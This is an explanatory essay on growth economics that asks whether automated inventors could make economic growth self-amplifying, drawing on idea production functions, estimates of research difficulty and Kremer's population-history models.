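# Robot inventors and self-amplifying economic growth

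## How invention drives growth, and what accelerating growth means

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Some of it comes from adding workers and machines. In most modern growth theory, though, sustained growth in income per person comes from invention, which means new ideas that let the same workers and machines produce more. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, and people have done nearly all of the inventing behind that rise.

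A robot inventor is any machine, physical or software, that does the work of invention and that an economy can make more of by spending output on it. Inventions raise output, the extra output pays for more robot inventors, and they produce more inventions, so growth can amplify itself. Human inventors also enjoy living in a richer economy, but in modern societies their numbers don't grow faster because of it. The economics writer Matt Clancy draws this contrast in *What if we could automate invention?*, an essay that explains a simplified version of the model in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) without equations.

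### Why ideas differ from other goods

If a firm gives one worker a computer, that worker becomes more productive. To do the same for a million workers, the firm needs a million computers. But once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, a million people can run it at the same time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) calls ideas "infinitely usable". The technical term is nonrival, and the point was central to the work that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize in 2018.

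Income per person depends on the number of computers or buildings per person, but on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use every idea. This gives an economy what economists call increasing returns. Building an exact copy of a factory, with identical machines and land and the same number of workers, doubles output without anyone having to invent the factory again. If the design also improves, output more than doubles. That extra output can sustain a feedback loop, provided the economy can double its physical inputs.

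### The idea production function

Growth economists compress the process of invention into a single rule. This form of it goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

new ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is technology, the stock of useful ideas. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists measure A by how much output the same inputs yield, which they call total factor productivity. (This is an imperfect gauge: it also moves when an economy gets better or worse at putting people in the right jobs, without anyone inventing anything.) R is research effort, in the simplest case a head count of inventors, human or robot. Dividing both sides by A gives a version that is easier to think with:

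growth rate of technology = R^λ ÷ A^β

More effort raises the growth rate, and a larger stock of ideas already found lowers it.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the output of new ideas responds to the number of inventors. At λ = 1, twice as many inventors produce twice as many new ideas in a year. The exponent falls below one when inventors duplicate each other's work, as rivals in a patent race do. At λ = 0.5, doubling the inventors yields only 41% more ideas.

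Even a constant λ may overstate the benefit of adding researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the standard assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can split a problem into useful pieces, work on them simultaneously and recombine the results. This limit matters a good deal if automation suddenly multiplies the number of "researchers". The author still thinks that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

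The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how fast invention gets harder. With λ = 1, each 1% rise in A requires β% more research effort to keep the growth rate constant. β is usually positive, mainly because people find the easy ideas first, which economists call fishing out. Another reason is the burden of knowledge: as the stock of ideas grows, each new inventor has more to learn before reaching the frontier. Old discoveries also help with new ones, and when β is between zero and one, they help enough that a research team of fixed size finds more new ideas each year than it used to, though too few to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. When β is above one, the team finds fewer new ideas each year.

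It matters for machine inventors which of these causes dominates. Aghion and colleagues note that an AI able to absorb far more of the existing literature than any person might escape the burden of knowledge. Fishing out would presumably limit AI as much as it limits people, since being a better researcher doesn't increase the number of easy ideas left to find.

Jones, drawing on work he did with Nicholas Bloom and others, puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole. At that value, each time technology doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times (2³) as much research effort. For Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, β is only about 0.2. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold over roughly half a century, but that increase was small relative to the improvement in chips, whose density grew by a steady 35% a year. For corn and soybeans,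 Jones reports values of around 6 or 7.

These estimates of β assume that λ is 1. Researchers can estimate the ratio of the two exponents better than either one alone, because they observe how fast technology and research effort grew. If λ were 0.5, the economy-wide β would be about 1.5. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research: the percentage rise in technology that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually brings. The estimate of r for the US economy is about one third, so permanently doubling the number of inventors would eventually leave technology about 26% higher than it would otherwise be.

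The doubling would raise the growth rate only temporarily, because the rising difficulty of invention would bring it back down. Jones calculates how long the decline takes in an economy where technology starts out growing at 2% a year and has a long-run rate of 1%. Half of the excess growth disappears in 14 years if β is 3, but this takes about 200 years if β is 0.2, long enough that a temporary boost would be hard to tell from a permanent one.

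### Slowing, exponential and accelerating growth

In economics, growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant, slowing when that rate falls, and accelerating when it keeps rising. People often use "exponential" more loosely to mean "faster and faster".

An economy of size 1 that grows by a constant 2% a year is 2.7 times larger after 50 years. If the growth rate instead starts at 2% and rises in proportion to the economy's size, the first doubling takes 25 years, by which time growth has reached 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so the economy becomes infinite at year 50. The table compares these two paths with a third, on which the growth rate falls in inverse proportion to the economy's size. Growth rates are in brackets.

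| Year | Slowing | Exponential | Accelerating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.5 (1.3%) | 1.6 (2%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 40 | 1.8 (1.1%) | 2.2 (2%) | 5.0 (10%) |
| 48 | 2.0 (1.0%) | 2.6 (2%) | 25 (50%) |
| 50 | 2.0 (1.0%) | 2.7 (2%) | infinite |

For the first 25 years the accelerating economy would be fairly easy to mistake for a healthy ordinary one.

The date at which the economy's size would become infinite depends heavily on how steeply the growth rate climbs. Aghion and colleagues solve the general case, in which the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size raised to some power φ (phi). Size then becomes infinite after 1/(φ × starting growth rate) years. If growth starts at 2%, that is year 50 with φ = 1 and year 500 with φ = 0.1. In the second case, growth accelerates but stays slow for a very long time, since a doubling of the economy lifts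 the growth rate only from 2% to 2.14%.

Economists call a growth path on which output becomes infinite at a definite date a finite-time singularity. Aghion and colleagues call it a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate also rises without bound, but output remains finite at every date. Their example is an economy where machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady pace.

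No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, so a model that predicts a singularity is being used outside the range where it holds. The sensible interpretation is that growth becomes very fast until something the model leaves out limits it. One possible limit, which Jones considers, is a best possible idea that cannot be improved on. A fully automated economy would then reach the ceiling on technology in finite time. After that, it could grow only exponentially, by building more machines to the same designs.

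### Testing the strength of a feedback loop

The kind of growth an economy gets depends on how strongly technology helps create new technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed.

The test is to trace every route by which a higher level of technology leads to more new ideas per year, multiply the elasticities along each route, and add up the results. If the sum is above one, growth accelerates without outside help. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth slows. The threshold is one because the growth rate is the number of new ideas per year divided by the existing stock. If a 1% larger stock brings more than 1% more new ideas each year, the growth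 rate rises.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in β can decide whether growth accelerates or slows. Any idea production function of the form above contains one short loop, from technology straight back to new ideas, with a strength of 1 − β. If β is 0.3, this loop has a strength of 0.7, which is less than 1, so growth slows if there are no other loops. Now add a longer loop in which 1% more technology raises output by 1%, 1% more output raises research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more effort raises new ideas by 0.8%. Its strength is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which brings the total to 1.1, and growth accelerates. If β is 0.5 instead, the total is only 0.9, and growth slows even with the longer loop.

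In a famous argument, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some other input slows the loop.

The test can be simplified by multiplying r, the returns to research, by the percentage by which research effort rises when technology rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the product exceeds one. In the example, effort rises by 0.5%, so the product is 1.3 when β is 0.3 (r is about 2.7) and 0.8 when β is 0.5 (r is 1.6).

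In a modern economy with human inventors, the elasticity of the number of inventors with respect to output is roughly zero, so the product of elasticities around any loop that includes this link is also roughly zero. Only the short loop remains, and any positive β keeps its product below one. The economy can still grow at a steady rate, but only if the number of inventors keeps rising for reasons outside the loop.

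Elasticities change as an economy changes, so a sum above one today guarantees acceleration only today. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely in AI, because AI systems will probably help more with some parts of the work than with others. The sum also assumes that only technology accumulates. If machines accumulate too, each stock can speed the growth of the other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore arrange the elasticities in a grid, with an entry for the effect of every stock on the growth of every other. The grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number, replaces the sum, and the threshold is still one.

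### Accumulable inputs

An accumulable input is one that an economy can increase by reinvesting output. Machines are the standard example. Each year the economy uses part of its output to build new machines, and the stock grows if it builds more than wear out. Land isn't accumulable, and neither are modern populations, although populations once were, when more food meant more people.

The earlier factory argument depends on this distinction. An economy that doubles every physical input and also improves its designs more than doubles its output. Reinvestment can achieve this only if it can double the inputs, which it can't do while invention needs people. Once machines do all the inventing, increasing returns apply to things the economy can accumulate. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the result is a singularity as long as β is below one, even if a fixed number of people still make the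 goods.

The economy-wide estimate of 3 is far from meeting this demanding condition. Trammell and Korinek, who review what growth theory implies if AI can do essentially all work, put more weight on automating production than on automating research. They argue that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it on its own.

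To judge a particular case, one has to ask what sets the number of inventors. There is a loop, whose strength one can try to measure, if output sets that number through reinvestment, but not if fertility sets it independently of income. One also has to ask how fast invention gets harder, since a loop that accelerates growth at the β of computer chips can die out at the β of the whole economy. Invention also needs more than inventors. Experiments use up materials, equipment and time, and people may have to keep doing some tasks for a long while. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else when they go slowly.

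## Human inventors in a modern economy

When people do all the inventing and their numbers don't depend on income, growth can be steady but not self-amplifying. Clancy works through an economy like this before he adds robots, using assumptions he chose for simplicity and admits are unrealistic.

Clancy measures technology on the Kardashev scale, a hypothetical ranking of civilisations by how much energy they can harness. A Type 1 civilisation harnesses all the energy that reaches its planet from its star, a Type 2 civilisation all the energy of its star, and a Type 3 civilisation all the energy of its galaxy. Each type uses about ten billion times as much energy as the one below it. Clancy divides the gap between one type and the next into ten steps, each a tenfold increase in energy use. Humanity is at roughly 0.7, three steps short of Type 1.

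Everyone in his imaginary world invents full time. The population grows by 0.7% a year however rich the world becomes, so it doubles every century. Each step of invention takes twice as many inventor-years (one person's work for one year) as the one before.

Under these assumptions, the world climbs one step every century indefinitely. Each step takes twice as much work as the last, but there are also twice as many people to do it. After a thousand years, the world uses ten billion times as much energy as it did at the start.

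Clancy then changes the rate of population growth. At 1.4%, the number of inventors doubles every 50 years and the world climbs two steps a century. With no population growth, each step takes twice as long as the one before. These are long-run results, which take a while to appear after population growth changes. The table shows how many years each step takes if population growth switches from 0.7% to a new rate just as a step begins.

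| Population growth | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (no change) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.4% | 79 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 50 |
| 0% | 144 | 289 | 577 | 1,154 | doubles each time |

The three steps to Type 1 take 300 years in the baseline, about 195 years if population growth doubles, and about 1,000 years if it stops. When population growth rises, progress accelerates for a while and then settles at a new pace.

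It isn't important that everyone in this world is an inventor. If only a fixed fraction of people were, the number of inventors would still grow at the same rate as the population.

### The growth rate that people can sustain

Jones's 1995 paper contains the general result behind this arithmetic. In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology is R^λ ÷ A^β, where R is research effort and A is technology. This fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same percentage rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives:

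steady growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort ÷ β

An economy tends towards this rate. If technology is growing faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and growth slows, and if technology is growing more slowly, growth speeds up.

Clancy's world, where energy use rises tenfold each time the number of inventors doubles, fits the formula. With λ = 1, the difficulty exponent β is log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 0.3. Dividing population growth of 0.7% a year by 0.3 gives energy growth of about 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century.

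*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates a β of 3.1 for the real economy, using US data from 1930 to 2015 and assuming that λ is 1. With that β, if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year (4 ÷ 3.1). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses nearly the same figure, 1.25%, for annual technological growth in a world without advanced AI.

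Suppose that research effort stayed at its current level. With β at 3.1, the growth rate of technology would halve once technology had risen by 25%, because 1.25^3.1 is about 2. This would take about 25 years. After a century, growth would be down to about 0.26% a year, and technology would stand at 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.6 times if effort had kept growing by 4% a year. Growth would never stop completely, but technology would take almost two centuries to double and far longer to double again.

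Human-driven growth is "constant regardless of richness" in the sense that output doesn't appear in the formula. If two economies have the same λ, β and population growth, then in the long run technology grows at the same percentage rate in both, even if one is ten times as rich as the other. The richer one gains more in absolute terms each year, since its 1.3% is of a larger income. If a windfall doubled output overnight, it wouldn't add any inventors the next year, so it wouldn't add any inventions either, leaving aside any equipment the money could buy for inventors.

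Ideas cross borders, so a country's growth depends on the population of all the countries whose researchers add to the common stock of ideas, rather than on its own birth rate. Jones points out that Luxembourg and Singapore, which have few researchers of their own, also grow because of ideas from abroad.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured β

Estimating β requires measures of technology and of the research effort behind it over the same years. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity. They measured effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives an "effective number of researchers". Effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, while productivity growth was flat or falling. If β were zero, productivity growth should have risen along with effort. With λ at 1, β is the growth rate of effort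 divided by the growth rate of technology.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and rate it as good for rough estimates, but they find problems with both measures. Estimates of total factor productivity depend, for instance, on how economists value schooling, so a different way of valuing it yields a different history of technology. Dividing by wages doesn't fully correct the measure of effort either, since the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. More worryingly, they report that in many fields no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. It is hard to believe that research effort has no effect, so this result presumably reflects the limits of the data.

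The choice of λ matters less. Setting it at 0.75 lowers the estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4 but hardly changes the steady growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products, to check that the economy-wide result wasn't an artefact of adding unlike things together. They could use only cases where they could match the research to the improvement. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but couldn't work out how to count the relevant research, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. In essentially every case they completed, β was positive.

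Some critics accept the numbers from Bloom and colleagues but dispute how to interpret them. According to the OECD, the argument is mainly about whether research effort per constant *percentage* improvement was the right measure. If a team adds the same number of bushels to a field's yield every year, the yield's percentage growth rate falls, but one could reasonably deny that the team's ideas are getting harder to find. This team has a β of 1 in the idea production function. The objection is much weaker at a β of 3, where the absolute gains from a team of constant size shrink too.

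Another possibility is that inventors find ideas as easily as ever but have more trouble selling them, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests. The measured β would then partly reflect what happens to inventions after they are made.

### What wealth can buy, and for how long

A richer society can afford to keep people in school for longer and to employ a larger share of them as researchers. Historically, this has been an important way for wealth to speed up invention. But neither years of schooling nor the research share of the workforce can rise forever, since schooling is limited by the human lifespan and the research share can't exceed 100%. Once the research share stops rising, the number of researchers again grows only as fast as the population.

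Jones estimates how much of past US growth came from temporary sources of this kind. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, which he divides up as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it can't continue for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More schooling per person | 0.5 | Lifetimes are finite |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of existing talent and resources | 0.3 | At best, nothing goes to waste |
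| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can, if the population keeps growing |

By this accounting, more than 80% of the growth came from temporary sources. If these all ran out and population growth stayed at 1% a year, living standards would rise by about 0.3% a year. Income per person would then take roughly two centuries to double, compared with 35 years at the historical rate.

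Some of these entries are much better supported than others. Average schooling rose by just under a year per decade during the twentieth century, and an extra year raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%, so the 0.5 points for schooling follow fairly directly. Schooling has also clearly levelled off since the 1990s. The 0.3 points for better use of talent come from one estimate of the gains from declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones says the figure is only provisional.

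The split between population growth and the research share is the weakest part of the calculation. Jones attributes one percentage point of growth to new ideas, assumes returns to research of one third, and assigns whatever population growth doesn't explain to the rising research share. If returns were one half, population growth would account for 0.5 points, and the temporary share of growth would fall to about 75%, which is still most of it. Jones describes the exercise as back-of-the-envelope.

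Better education probably can't make up indefinitely for a lack of additional researchers. If each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, twenty years raise it by a fixed amount, and twenty years will do the same for her grandchildren. A 1988 model by the economist Robert Lucas does allow researchers' skill to grow exponentially, but it requires, in Jones's illustration, that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital (skill and knowledge) learns twice as much per hour at school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this.

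The number of researchers, however, is still far below its ceiling. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among the world's more than 7 billion people, or one or two per thousand. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors even in 2016. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold, which would eventually raise the level of technology by 44% to 91%. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. This temporary source of growth could therefore last a very long time, and growth needn't slow to 0.3% soon.

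Growth in research effort has already slowed in rich countries. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If those declines were permanent, long-run growth would fall proportionally, by about a third. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones doubts that Chinese research should count in full, because some of it went into catching up with technology that existed elsewhere.

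### A shrinking population

The formula for steady growth assumes that research effort grows. Birth rates in rich countries make that doubtful in the long run. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, but the average for high-income countries in 2015–2020 was 1.7.

With a constant number of researchers, technology grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. With a shrinking number, Jones finds that it does have one:

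highest level ÷ current level = (1 + β × g ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here g is the current growth rate of technology and η (eta) is the rate at which the number of researchers falls. If g is 1.3% a year, λ is 1, β is 3.1 and η is 0.5% a year, technology levels off at about twice its current level. If η is 1% a year instead, the limit is about 1.7 times the current level.

There is a limit because total future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, all future researchers together will do only as much work as today's number of researchers would do in 200 years, however long humanity lasts. Even if invention doesn't get harder (β = 0), there is still a limit, though in the same example it is higher, at about 13 times the current level.

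Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario, after a book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards stagnate while the population slowly vanishes. In these models, an average of 2.2 children per woman leads to exponential growth forever, while an average of 1.9 leads to stagnation.

### Rival theories

Everything so far assumes a positive β, which not all growth theorists accept. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. In Clancy's world, each step would then take the same number of inventor-years, and the pace of the steps would double every century along with the population. Human inventors would produce accelerating growth, driven by population growth rather than wealth.

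Jones objected in 1995 that history looks nothing like this. Both the population and the share of people doing research had risen greatly over the previous century, but economic growth hadn't sped up. His solution was to make β positive, which gives what economists call a semi-endogenous model. Research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

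The main alternative keeps Romer's idea that a fixed research effort can sustain exponential growth, but applies it to each product separately. The economist Philip Trammell describes these models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*. When the population grows, the extra researchers develop new products, because each innovator needs a monopoly on something to recover the cost of inventing it. The number of researchers per product therefore stays the same, and so does the rate at which each product gets cheaper to make. Consumers value the wider range of products, so population growth still raises economic growth somewhat, but it doesn't make economic growth accelerate.

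The two theories' predictions differ most once the population has stopped growing. Economic growth then gradually fades in the semi-endogenous model but continues at a steady rate indefinitely in the second-wave model.

Bloom and colleagues studied individual products partly to settle this dispute. They found that β was not close to zero for computer chips or corn, which suggests that a fixed research effort could not sustain exponential progress on either product. Jones thinks this casts doubt on the second-wave models. Trammell replies, following Philippe Aghion and others, that entrepreneurs may drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. The β of any one product could then be high without slowing the economy as a whole. Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in technological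 progress per unit of research effort. Other explanations he mentions are growing red tape and researchers' time lost to rent-seeking (competing for existing wealth without creating more).

He also found a flaw, which he calls excess variety, in nearly all the second-wave models. In these models, people can make up for a lack of new products by consuming enough of the old ones, and a constant number of researchers per product makes that product's efficiency grow exponentially. If a society cuts its range of products and moves the researchers to those that remain, each product has more researchers and improves faster. If the range shrinks towards zero quickly enough, the models imply infinite output in arbitrarily little time. Nobody can shrink a product range without limit or retrain researchers instantly, but if the models were right, even a partial version should have brought enormous gains,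 and any country or large firm could have tried it long ago.

Trammell sees two possible responses, which lead to very different predictions about automated research. One is to accept that the economy has been this wasteful, with each entrepreneur reinventing what others had already invented in order to own a patent on it. Automated researchers could then produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products. They wouldn't need to be smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago, or able to build copies of themselves. He considers this response much less plausible than the other.

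The other is to assume that extra researchers on the same product soon become almost useless, as in the earliest second-wave model, which Alwyn Young published in 1998. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. In the extreme case, no product's efficiency can improve faster than some maximum rate, say 2% a year. Full automation would still make growth accelerate, because robots would build more robots and gradually get better at it. But the rate at which the robots multiplied would rise by no more than 2% a year, so that rate would take at least about 35 years to double. The growth rate would rise without limit, perhaps quite slowly, and output would remain finite at every date, whereas full automation in a semi-endogenous model can lead to a finite-time singularity.

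## Farming societies, where more food meant more inventors

In farming societies, the number of human inventors grew when output rose. A better plough or a hardier crop meant more food, which kept more people alive, and some of those people came up with further improvements. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled this loop and tested the model on population figures going back a million years.

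### How the loop worked

Half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that the food supply limits population. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra person adds less to output than the one before:

output = A × P^(1−s)

income per person = A ÷ P^s

Here A is technology, P is population and s is land's share of output. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of s. At some level of income, births balance deaths. When income is above that level, the population grows until crowding brings income back down, and the reverse happens when income is below it. Kremer assumes at first that this adjustment is immediate, so income per person never changes and population depends only on technology. With s at one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

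The other half of the model concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everybody can use the result. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population, as in Romer's model (λ = 1 and β = 0). Since population grows 1/s times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = g × P ÷ s

where g is research productivity per person. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity.

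The economist Ester Boserup proposed a different link between population and invention: crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer objects that, if so, people would have put less effort into inventing as their incomes rose, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history.

Growth can accelerate in this model even if invention gets harder. With the general idea production function, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ − s×β), so growth accelerates if the exponent is above zero. If λ is 1 and s is one third, β has to be below 3. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern US economy, 3.1, is slightly too high. But Kremer also considers a version in which tools and other capital grow along with output and land's share, s, is only a tenth. The exponent is then about 0.7 at the same β, and growth clearly accelerates. The prediction is therefore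 sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well for ancient economies. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) likewise found that the model may stop predicting acceleration if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer's first test was to compare the size of the world's population with its growth rate in 37 periods since 1,000,000 BC. His population figures imply these averages over longer stretches:

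| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0004% | 198,000 |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 | 0.037% | 1,850 |
| 1–1600 | 170 | 0.073% | 950 |
| 1600–1900 | 545 | 0.36% | 190 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.0% | 67 |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.9% | 37 |

In his main regression, each extra billion people is associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and growth is near zero when the population is near zero, as the model predicts. Population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gives longer periods more weight. He gets similar results using population series from three other historians.

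The match is much looser in the early periods than these figures suggest. The population was about 40 times as large in AD 1 as in 10,000 BC, yet it grew only twice as fast in the period after the later date as in the period after the earlier one. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests also interrupted the trend by stopping growth between 1200 and 1400, as did the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty between 1600 and 1650.

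Population growth could also accelerate if technology sped up its own growth, regardless of how many people there were. Kremer calculates that each doubling of technology would then have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near that much.

### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's second test was a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so their technology should have advanced faster. The table compares the regions in about 1500, when European voyages renewed contact.

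| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

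If population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. That is suggestive, but five regions is a small sample, and larger land masses may also have had more plants and animals worth domesticating. The exact numbers don't fit especially well either. When Kremer sets the model to match the Old World's density, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the table's estimate. Still, the test has the advantage of relying mainly on land areas and conditions in 1500, rather than on a detailed history of ancient populations.

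### Projecting the trend forward

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and extended it until it became infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Roodman (2020) made a more careful attempt in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, using world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate depends on output raised to a power B, along with a constant and random shocks. The effects of these shocks persist, so an epidemic in one century can delay all later growth.

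Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by a little under half. When the model is projected forward from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman doesn't believe its literal prediction. The model leaves out limits on natural resources, for instance. When he simulates a related economy that uses up its resources as it grows, output takes off and then collapses to zero.

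The date also depends on the data. It moves to 2060 if the series begins a million years ago and includes every year since 1950, and to 2175 if Roodman fits the model to population instead of output. Output grew faster during the industrial revolution than even his preferred version predicts, and since 1960 growth has fallen further behind the acceleration it projects.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

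Kremer and Roodman both rely heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that most of the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. For 35% of countries, McEvedy and Jones assumed the same percentage growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also defended their estimate of world population in AD 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted an exponential curve. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

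Kremer anticipated some of this criticism. He argues that random errors would tend to hide a link between population and growth, and that an assumption of exponential growth would bias the figures against his model. This is a good answer to the charge that the data had his conclusion built in, but the guesses are still not evidence. Without them, we know mainly that growth was very slow in prehistory and much faster after 1500, and a single jump in the growth rate would also produce that pattern.

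Roodman tested how much errors in his output figures matter by shifting them all up, then all down, by their estimated margins of error, which are widest for the earliest dates. The median year moved only to 2043 or 2050, but errors in opposite directions would distort growth rates more. According to a mostly critical reply to Garfinkel, even the apparent rise in growth after AD 1 is sensitive to a 1.5-fold error in that year's population estimate.

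Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that the growth rate was proportional to population raised to a power between −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth, so it can't distinguish exponential growth from mild acceleration. Roodman pointed out in reply that any power above zero eventually produces a singularity, so rejecting a value of 1 doesn't rule out a singularity, and Garfinkel agreed.

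Garfinkel thinks that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as smooth acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier modelled history as a series of exponential eras, each with its own growth rate. Roodman objects that this approach has little theory behind it, because taken literally it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were there from the start. Garfinkel's critic adds that a model with three eras has more adjustable parameters and still fits the period since 1500 badly, because the growth rate kept rising throughout. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries needn't follow a neat curve. Some of the early increase may also have been a fluke, since potatoes and maize from the Americas fed a larger Old World population.

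Even if growth has come in jumps, it could still accelerate further. According to Roodman, Hanson extrapolated from past eras to a future one in which the economy doubles in a matter of days.

The remaining disagreement is about causes. Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial economies. Farming economies depended on plants and muscles for energy, for instance, and lacked modern financial and political institutions. He describes one explanation, from the economic historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised English wages. High wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. In this explanation, trade has to account for the start of the rise in growth between 1500 and 1800, because coal hardly mattered until the nineteenth century. The critic asks why so many separate causes should all have changed at about the same time.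 Garfinkel suggests they may have triggered one another, though he admits the existing accounts are not very satisfying.

Garfinkel also suspects that Kremer gives too much credit to invention, since farming populations grew partly by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals. If so, the link from more people to more ideas was weaker than in the model. The link from more food to more people is better supported. Kremer cites a survey of empirical studies which found that, over most of history, population growth increased with income when incomes were low.

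### The demographic transition

After the demographic transition, the change from high to low birth rates as societies develop, more food no longer led to more people. The timing of the transition varied between countries. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Worldwide, women had an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 by 2015–2020, according to United Nations figures that Roodman reports. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had halved by 2020.

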